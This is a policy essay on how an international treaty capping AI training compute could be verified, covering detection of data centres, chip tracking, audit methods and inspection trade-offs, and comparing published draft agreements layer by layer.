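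Electricity records can also help identify data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A site with a hundred chips draws 100 kilowatts and does not stand out among millions of American commercial customers. A state can also refuse to share its utilities' records, or generate the power on site.

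All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even when the equipment is underground, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country.

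### Stricter caps need smaller sites

The size of site that inspectors must find depends on the cap. The table uses the earlier conversion of 10^15 FLOP per second per H100.

| Cap | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | Site that reaches the cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours | About 130 chips, cooled like a shop |
| 10^25 | 3.2 years | 116 days | 12 days | About 1,300 chips, cooled like a hotel |
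| 10^26 | 32 years | 3.2 years | 116 days | About 13,000 chips, with cooling towers |
| 10^27 | 317 years | 32 years | 3.2 years | About 130,000 chips, drawing some 130 megawatts |

Satellites are less useful for detecting violations of stricter compute caps. They help enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because a violator using a single site needs one large enough to stand out. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, they help only against a violator who wants to finish quickly, since 1,000 chips can reach the cap in under four months. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they hardly help.

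Even with a cap of 10^26, a state could split a training run among smaller sites. The problem also gets worse with time, because the cap might have to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 in two years to keep up with better training methods.

### Following the chips

Buildings reveal so little under a strict cap that inspectors need to know where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and training can be spread across distant sites.

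A chip registry would record each chip from the factory through packaging to the data centre that installs it. If it covered every new chip, the parties would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would be hard because existing records have gaps. Epoch AI's count, cited earlier, matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 3 million, or 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

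Epoch AI did not match 4.5 million chips to a company. Investigators could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Nobody could plausibly gather a million chips in one secret place, but 1% of them would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in four months if each performed as well as an H100.

Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from a registry. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Institute for Progress estimates that they make up about a fifth of China's current supply of AI computing power. The institute's 7% forecast, mentioned earlier, was for the end of 2027.

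A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, but novel, meaning nobody yet uses it to check exports. It can detect a missing chip but can't recover it. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place, so against a state the method is only as reliable as the chip's protection from tampering.

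### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of doing this. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, which are taps on the network between chips and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In principle, any one of the six could verify an agreement by itself.

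The table adds inspectors and a chip registry, and leaves out national intelligence, whose readiness outsiders can't judge.

| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Usable now, if the state admits them | They see hardware, not computation |
| Chip registry | Feasible now for new chips | Gaps for chips already sold |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs computers that both sides trust | Covers only what the developer declares |
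| Network taps and power sensors | Partly designed, with the analysis unsolved | A clever cheat could imitate permitted work |
| Security features in chips | Common in basic form, not proven against states | The supplier may have built in a backdoor |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Nobody knows how often they would work |

Rerunning declared work is the closest thing to an audit. The developer logs each job with its code, data and copies of the weights saved as it runs. Inspectors pick stretches of the log at random, repeat them on a trusted computer and compare the results. If 5% of the logged stretches are false, repeating 60 of them gives about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If only 1% are false, inspectors need to repeat about 300 for the same chance.

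In practice, the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors comparing results have to tolerate small mismatches, and a developer can try to hide cheating within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data designed to fool the rerun. This matters especially for inference, where a developer could claim to have produced the same answers twice.

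Inspectors then add up the declared work and compare it with the most the site could have done, estimated from its power use. Scher and Thiergart call this *compute accounting*. Any computation the inspectors can't explain could have been used to cheat. A site with 10,000 H100s can do about 7.8x10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so under a 10^24 FLOP cap the unexplained part must stay below 1.3%. For a site with 100,000 chips, the limit is 0.13% under the same cap, or 13% under a 10^26 FLOP cap.

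This is a reason to doubt Koopmanschap and Barten's view that monitoring known chips doesn't get fundamentally harder as the cap falls. They reason that inspectors watch each chip individually and can shut down the whole site as a last resort. A shutdown would work, but no government will agree to one every time the accounts are off by 1%.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to limit how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to join a large training run. The method needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But by the conversion used here, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about 90 days, so a training cap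 at that level would require smaller groups.

Devices attached to chips could give inspectors more information. One proposal puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, where it can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it talks to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that the two sides wouldn't have to agree on a processor they both trust. This design is still a schematic, and it would supply only raw evidence, so inspectors would need further methods to decide whether the work was allowed.

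Some of the on-chip technology is already on sale. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates its use for inference as near-term and attributes the delay to product decisions. Google, for instance, offers such protected machines to cloud developers but doesn't run its Gemini service on them. This technology might satisfy a customer, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

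Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research, but that greater access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. However, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools. People on site can count chips, watch the doors and confirm that machines are off, but they need the code and the logs to know what the running machines are doing.

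Shih and colleagues are no more confident in the newest review, from November 2026. They divide the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and find that the methods vary in maturity. They also find that identifying arrangements both China and the United States could accept will require more research and testing, along with talks with public authorities and industry.

### Asking the people who work there

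Whistleblowers and interviews can help check the items in the lower half of the first table, where hardware is little help. For example, a researcher knows whether the company let a model review its own safety tests. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods, and warns that self-reporting by developers, which laws in the EU, the United States and China already require, doesn't replace outside checks.

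Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 92% if 500 people know, but under 10% if 20 do. A secret run on 130 chips needs few staff, and a state would pick them for loyalty, so this method also weakens as the cap gets stricter.

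### What inspection gives away

Even with better tools, arms control would still face an old problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. When no level of monitoring does both, no deal is possible.

Their model first considers a deal without inspections, in which each side relies on its own intelligence. With two of their terms combined, such a deal can hold only if:

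δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival's intelligence catches a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. G is what a cheat gains by succeeding, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward at risk multiplied by the chance that the cheating becomes known, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

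τ depends largely on what an agreement regulates. It is high for large data centres and close to zero for internal use. A belief that the winner of the AI race takes everything raises G, so even a fairly good chance of detection may not be enough. Inspectors can raise τ, but their access could help a rival choose targets or recruit spies, which may weaken the inspected state if relations break down.

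Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three sets of cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that general arms limits would have required because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

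This history suggests that an AI agreement is most likely to start with large sites and chips. The drawback is that competition would continue in whatever the agreement left out, as it did with the cruisers that the Washington Naval Treaty did not cap.

Inspectors can learn a lot just by looking around a missile base, but they learn little from visiting an AI data centre until somebody opens the logs. They may then learn nearly everything, including how to copy the best model. Writers for Lawfare think *privacy-preserving* computation could solve this problem. One side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other receives only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. An inspector could learn that a training run stayed under the cap without seeing the model.

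This idea also has support outside the United States. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of some computations, but it leaves two gaps for an agreement. A proof about declared work doesn't rule out undeclared work elsewhere. And where the proof relies on security features in the chip, China would have to trust an American designer such as Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of the on-chip approach.

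### Whether China could be checked

David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to Trump, said in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any AI commitment. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The distrust is mutual. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies.

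Sacks's claim is too sweeping. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They could verify some agreements with existing hardware. His claim is close to true of a ban on research, a rule on internal use or a 10^24 cap, at least with today's tools. It is wrong about a rule against building undeclared sites with 100,000 chips, because satellites could largely check compliance without China's permission.

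In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that an agreement should make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. This standard is more useful than certainty. Under it, a method that catches a third of violations may be enough against a state with much to lose and little to gain from cheating, but not if one undetected training run could decide the AI race.

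Governments have not yet begun to build any of this into their diplomacy. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel Washington and Beijing agreed to in September include no verification or enforcement mechanisms. Export controls may be the quickest place to start, since the United States already needs to know where its chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using export controls to test methods that a later agreement could adopt. This could expose weak methods before a treaty depends on them, since a location check that fails against smugglers would also fail against a state.

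## Why published proposals combine several objects

Few regulated objects are both easy to check and closely tied to the danger, so most published drafts regulate several, each making up for a weakness in another. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by four MIRI researchers including Scher, Abecassis and Barnett. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and want to stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. People could keep using today's models. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

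### The MIRI draft, layer by layer

The draft's central rule bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit training compute. Their threshold, which they call a best guess, is about a third of the 3x10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

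By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft's separate limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, is meant to stop people from improving these models much.

Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers may train only under supervision. Before starting, a developer hands over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods from an approved list. This band mainly supports the other rules. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest somebody has done forbidden research. Officials would also test the finished models to see how much capability a given number of FLOP now produces, and they could lower the ban's threshold if that capability kept rising.

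These limits could not be enforced on chips that nobody knows about. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would therefore have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters would be moved and their owners would use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report chips as broken and then secretly repair them.

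Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors should search for old chips even though new production will soon far exceed the existing stock, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also want inspectors to track every new chip, and a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's council could also limit yearly production, so that no party could build up a large stock, withdraw and race ahead. Monitoring alone wouldn't prevent that, because it works only while a party lets the inspectors in.

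Inspectors would still have to find out what the known chips are computing, and most of the tools for that are immature. If they can't tell whether a cluster is doing forbidden work, the draft requires its owner to switch it off. Weak verification would then reduce owners' computing time instead of weakening the ban, which would give companies a reason to help develop better tools.

All of these rules count FLOP or chips, but better methods get more capability from each FLOP. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, until ordinary consumer computers were enough to train the models the rules target. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. They would therefore restrict research on training general-purpose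 AI and on training across scattered sites.

They would also restrict work on manufacturing AI chips and designing more efficient ones. This would keep hidden data centres from becoming harder to find, because more efficient chips draw less power for the same work.

To enforce the research rules, officials could interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. There is a precedent for helping them find other jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could still do forbidden research unnoticed. But unless their discovery drastically cut the need for compute, they would need a large cluster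 to use it, and the chip rules would cover that cluster.

The draft does little to regulate inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that running existing models did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the development of superintelligence. They added that once a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement must control inference as well as training. Anthropic has since reported on Claude's part in its research, which makes the first judgement doubtful, so a version written now would probably need rules on how developers use their own models.

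### Why sixteen chips

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, partly for convenience. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. But the number also has to fit the limits on training. By the earlier conversion, sixteen H100s do 1.6x10^16 FLOP per second, so the times to reach two of the limits are:

10^22 / (1.6x10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

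10^24 / (1.6x10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Scher and colleagues get almost the same results, because they also assume 8-bit numbers at half the peak speed. An owner of sixteen chips could therefore reach the supervised band without permission in a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models in that band have so far appeared harmless. Breaking the ban on larger runs would take all sixteen chips two years of continuous use, and a coworker might report the owner in that time.

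The fit is worse for the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training, which sixteen chips can reach in about 72 days. Someone who downloaded a strong open model could break that limit on a cluster that is never inspected. Making this take two years as well would require a threshold of one or two chips, which nobody could enforce.

Small clusters could also work together. Ten clusters of sixteen chips each would need only 72 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a job or if their machines are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. It also limits an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. These definitions make this kind of cooperation illegal but don't help anyone detect it, so this part of the draft depends heavily on the restriction on research into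 training across scattered clusters.

The targets for registering clusters of different sizes follow the same arithmetic.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The target for finding clusters of 100 or 1,000 chips falls just before they could reach the banned level. The largest sites could reach it within hours, so governments would have to find them before the agreement took effect. The two-year target for the smallest clusters is hard to reconcile with the draft's 120-day deadline, but is probably more realistic.

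### How other drafts combine objects

Miotti's 2023 treaty has the same 10^24 ban but fewer layers. Developers training between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Governments would report their own large concentrations of hardware and later negotiate the creation of an agency to check these reports. The treaty deals with better training methods only by revising its thresholds. When announcing the draft, Miotti's co-author asked for further work to describe the compute limits in more detail.

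Miotti's ban also covers possessing or using a model above the threshold. Read as intended, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which already had customers. The ban needs no separate limit on further training, because nobody could lawfully keep a banned model to improve it. But a government cannot prove that it has deleted a model. MIRI's approach, which leaves old models in use and limits their improvement, is easier to check, at least on large clusters.

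Two proposals from 2025 set the ban a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and require licences from 10^25. They are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others at the campaign group ControlAI, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Both would license developers as well as training runs. *A Narrow Path* also requires a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however few FLOP it takes. That rule covers improvements that a FLOP limit misses, but inspectors would have to measure capability to enforce it.

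*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also both limit computing speed, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and their limits can be compared with MIRI's sixteen chips. A cluster at *A Narrow Path*'s upper limit of 10^19 FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at Aguirre's upper limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would need 116 days. Aguirre's limit therefore leaves much less time to notice a cheat who stays just below it.

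*Local detours on a narrow path*, written for a policy exercise run by Apart Research, argues that the ControlAI treaty would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. This objection seems to apply especially to licensing, which relies on each government to police companies it may direct.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of tools. Technical tools build limits into the chips, such as a licence that a chip needs to keep running. Traceability tools record where chips go and who buys computing time. Regulatory tools include export controls and production quotas. Built-in limits are little use if someone can buy a chip without them, and enforcing export controls requires records of where the chips went.

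The three legs of the tripod all depend on compute, so they would all weaken if better methods reduced the need for it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. The MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient methods, so its layers are less likely to all fail for the same reason.

In *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario also called Plan A, the AI Futures Project aims instead to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it thinks the technology would otherwise arrive, to 2040. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* describes the plan as an arms control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, it would track chips, monitor data centres, control training runs and give auditors rights of access. The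 plan would also make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, which could reduce the fear that someone is secretly ahead.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news digest, adds that audited "whitesites" would track 98.5% of chips. Under the plan, AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s when models matched human geniuses, to give researchers time to work on alignment.

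The table compares the drafts. Its figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Proposal | Aim | Objects | Banned | Licensed or monitored | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | Runs, further training, clusters, chip production and use, research | Above 10^24 FLOP; above 10^23 for further training | 10^22 to 10^24 | Need approval for each supervised run; researchers give interviews |
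| Miotti | Prevent human-level AI and superintelligence until states can control them | Runs, existing models, large hardware sites | Above 10^24 | 10^21 to 10^24 | Must show safeguards |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prevent misaligned superintelligence | Runs, computing speed, changes to models, developers | Above 10^27 | 10^25 to 10^27 | Need licences |
| Keep the Future Human | Prevent human-level general AI and superintelligence | Runs, computing speed, chips, developers | Above 10^27 | 10^25 to 10^27 | Need licences |
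| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Make a pause on large runs enforceable | Chips, their supply, buyers of compute | Above 10^25, though possibly only a trigger | Chips need licences to run | Pass identity checks to buy compute |
| AI Futures Project | Delay superintelligence until 2040 | Chips, data centres, runs, research | Stronger models, during a pause in the mid-2030s | Chips in audited sites | Work openly; followers may catch up |

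Adding rules does not always improve a proposal. Lifland and colleagues, who also belong to the AI Futures Project, suggest four options for pacing American companies and advise against using two of them together. After a temporary pause, the government would either set the minimum compute shares described earlier or limit which models companies may use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. If it chose compute shares, it would also measure models' capabilities regularly and adjust the shares if needed. Eventually it could limit the risk itself, for instance to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues think that rule would be ideal if governments ran it well, but warn that it depends heavily on subjective judgement.

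### Why the bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

The bans differ partly because drafters want to set them at different distances from existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold below the frontier to leave a margin in case dangerous models need less compute than expected. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* takes into account the strong capabilities of current models and the progress likely before any agreement takes effect.

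10^27 FLOP was probably above every model that existed when *A Narrow Path* appeared in April 2025, so a ban at that level would have limited future growth without affecting existing products. But by Fithian's estimate, GPT-6 Astra took at least 10^27 FLOP to train, so the same threshold would now be at or below the frontier.

A thousandfold difference in compute corresponds to a little over six years of progress if efficiency improves 3x a year, or three years at Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year. A 10^27 ban would therefore immediately allow capabilities that a fixed 10^24 ban would allow only three to six years later. Drafters can accept this if they think dangerous models need far more compute than present ones, but not if they suspect the danger is close.

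The drafts also count FLOP differently. Scher and colleagues convert operations to 16-bit equivalents or count all operations, whichever gives the higher total, so developers can't gain by changing the number format. Miotti's 32-bit definition doesn't prevent such gains.

*Keep the Future Human* counts much more computation, including data preparation, fine-tuning and, if another AI model produced the training data, the computation behind that model. The counting stops only where a human has significantly changed the material. Under this definition, a small model distilled from one just below 10^27 FLOP would also be close to the ban, even if its own training took a tiny fraction of that. In principle this closes the distillation loophole, though few developers could work out the total.

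Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal gives 10^25 as an example of an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny when a run crosses it. *How to Catch a GPU*, which shares an author with that proposal, lists the same figure as a ban. A drafter who copied the number without deciding whether it triggers scrutiny or a ban could end up with either of two different treaties.

### What most drafts leave out

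*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, lists which proposals use which methods for the three jobs of enforcement. The table shows the number of entries for the four drafts in that comparison that set numerical bans.

| Draft | Ban (FLOP) | Keep monitored chips compliant (15 methods) | Capture new chips (11 methods) | Find hidden chips (8 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
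| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

These counts don't measure how well the methods would work, and a single sentence in a draft can be enough for an entry. Still, two of the four have no method for finding hidden chips. They rely on owners to declare their chips, or on factory records, which are incomplete for chips already sold.

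Leaving out the search matters less when a ban's compute threshold is very high, because a single site able to reach 10^27 FLOP within 90 days would be difficult to hide, whereas one able to reach 10^25 FLOP in that time would not stand out. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal therefore needs a search much more than Aguirre's does.

*A Narrow Path* includes satellites, aircraft and checks on power use, but it does not track chip production or control chip exports, so new chips could keep reaching sites that those methods had missed. Only Scher and colleagues propose a substantial set of methods for all three jobs, and only they require owners to gather chips in monitored places.

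The other four proposals in the comparison are studies of verification, not complete agreements, and set no thresholds. All four include satellite surveillance and whistleblower protection, so a drafter who starts from Aguirre's text could use them to add the search measures it lacks.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. The MIRI draft gives each country its own verification programme and access to everything the coalition's technical staff collect. Either could ask for a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But this needs consensus on the coalition's council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would learn something from a veto, but would not find out what was at the site.

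*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits as the paper's version, but a council of fifteen approves inspections by majority vote. It also counts a supervised run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, whereas the paper requires written consent from both countries' inspectors. The paper's version is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but the website's would be better at exposing hidden chips.

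Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips than the MIRI draft can, at least at first. If 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count escaped tracking, that would be about 300,000 chips. Working together at H100 speed, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about an hour, so such tracking would be far too weak to enforce MIRI's ban. Under Plan A, declared companies would at first keep advancing with about 65 times as many chips as any secret project, which would struggle to overtake them. Once the pause began, the declared companies would stop but a secret project could keep going, so hidden chips would matter much more.

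## What combining objects costs and when a layer is worth it

The MIRI draft leaves fewer gaps than the other proposals, but its parties would have far more to negotiate, inspect and keep up to date. An extra layer is worth adding only if it catches enough cheating to justify that work.

### Where the costs come from

The draft by Scher and colleagues has 20 definitions, and they concede that their definition of AI is possibly too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. At least seven clauses leave details to annexes that nobody has written yet. The annexes would specify, among other things, what counts as an AI chip, how inspectors would monitor chip factories and how owners would destroy unwanted chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, as it left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. But the annexes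 would cover much of what two rivals are likely to argue about, so signing the main text would resolve less than it seemed to.

Some limits also depend on each other. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP ban, which is one reason for leaving clusters of that size alone. If training methods improved 3x in a year and the parties cut the ban to a third to compensate, the cluster limit would have to fall to about five chips to preserve the two years. H100s commonly come eight to a server, so a single server would then exceed the limit. Drafters could avoid negotiating the two numbers separately by writing a formula into the text:

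largest unmonitored cluster (in H100-equivalents) = cap in FLOP / (10^15 x warning time in seconds)

This would keep the limits consistent, but it wouldn't help anyone find a cluster of five chips.

Disputes are likely where two layers meet. Under the draft, two sixteen-chip clusters in different cities are both legal until they work on one job, when they become a single cluster that somebody should have declared. If the cities are in different countries, each government can argue that its half was small enough not to need declaring. For research split between countries, the article on research makes each state responsible for the part on its territory, but the article on training has no such clause. The same dispute could arise over the larger split runs described earlier.

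A similar problem arises when a model passes between developers. The draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training applies to each run, and developers have to report only runs above 10^22. Twelve developers could each add 9x10^21 FLOP to the same downloaded model and hand it on. The total would exceed 10^23 without any of them breaking a limit or having anything to report. The cumulative limit suggested earlier would cover this case, but each developer would need a reliable record of how much training the others had done.

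Inspectors can also see company secrets. The coalition's technical staff can read the code and data of a supervised run and ask for saved copies of the model, and the US and Chinese governments see everything the staff collect. But a later article denies governments access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. These provisions seem to conflict once the staff hold a copy of a model, and a company would want to know which one prevails before letting inspectors in.

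Low cluster limits put a burden on people who have never trained a frontier model. A university department with three eight-chip servers would have to declare each chip for a register that its government updates every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval. The definition of a monitored cluster also covers every supercomputer, and Scher and colleagues expect that some militaries and intelligence agencies may not want theirs monitored at all. A much broader clause would require members to get authorisation before selling non-members any chip from a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops.

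Few figures exist for staffing or cost. The members of the coalition's council would fund the regular budget, but the draft gives neither a total nor a headcount. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that enforcement costs rise as the compute limit falls, because more actors can exceed it, but does not estimate those costs. As a rough guide, American nuclear plants have two resident inspectors each. At that rate, the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts cited earlier would need 670 to 2,650 inspectors, and twice as many if Washington and Beijing each posted its own.

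Governments now spend little even on testing models. The US government's main AI testing centre has $15 million a year, and Britain's AISI has nearly $90 million, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. China has no central body for AI safety and divides the work between several agencies, some of which lack the technical skills.

Adding layers also slows ratification. The START nuclear treaty of 1991 took nine years of on-and-off negotiation and another three to enter into force. If training methods improved by only 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in nine years. Some layers would also need their own domestic laws, and a research ban would be especially contentious in the United States. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone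 discovers it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues expect several agreements to divide up the contents of their draft in practice.

The draft makes later changes quicker. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

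### A removal test

A layer is worth adding to an agreement only if someone can name a violation that the other layers would probably miss.

Suppose two states with frontier developers agree that neither will allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP. They start by sending inspectors to declared sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site could exceed the cap in 12 days, and only people who can check what the site is computing would know. But 1,000 chips in a building with cooling like a hotel's could exceed the cap in 116 days, and no inspector would visit because the site is below the size threshold.

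A registry of new chips would show if 1,000 of them left the factory and never reached a declared site, but it would not cover chips sold before the agreement. If around a million of those remained untraceable, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, they would be enough for a thousand secret clusters of 1,000 chips each. The agreement therefore also needs to require owners to declare existing clusters, and to include a search for undeclared ones. With two years' warning, the formula gives a limit of about 160 chips, so a laboratory with 20 eight-chip servers would not have to declare them.

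A research clause would not help detect the run on 1,000 chips or the unregistered stock, but it would make the cap weaken more slowly. If training becomes 10x more efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a run at the cap after two years would match a 10^27 FLOP run at the start. The parties could instead lower the cap tenfold each year, but after two years a hundred chips could exceed it in 12 days.

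The table adds three more layers that appear in published drafts.

| Layer | Violation that the others would probably miss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared large sites | A 12-day run on 10,000 declared chips | Keep |
| Registry of new chips | 1,000 new chips sent to an undeclared building | Keep |
| Declaration of old clusters, with a search | A 116-day run on 1,000 chips bought before the agreement | Keep |
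| Limit on further training | 9x10^24 FLOP added to a model that was already above the cap | Keep |
| Licences for developers | None, since a run above the cap is a violation with or without a licence | Drop |
| Limit on chip production | None while both states remain members, though it gives more warning if one leaves | Drop, unless the parties want that warning |
| Research clause | None, though it slows the decay of the cap | Drop from an agreement of a year or two; keep in one meant to last a decade |

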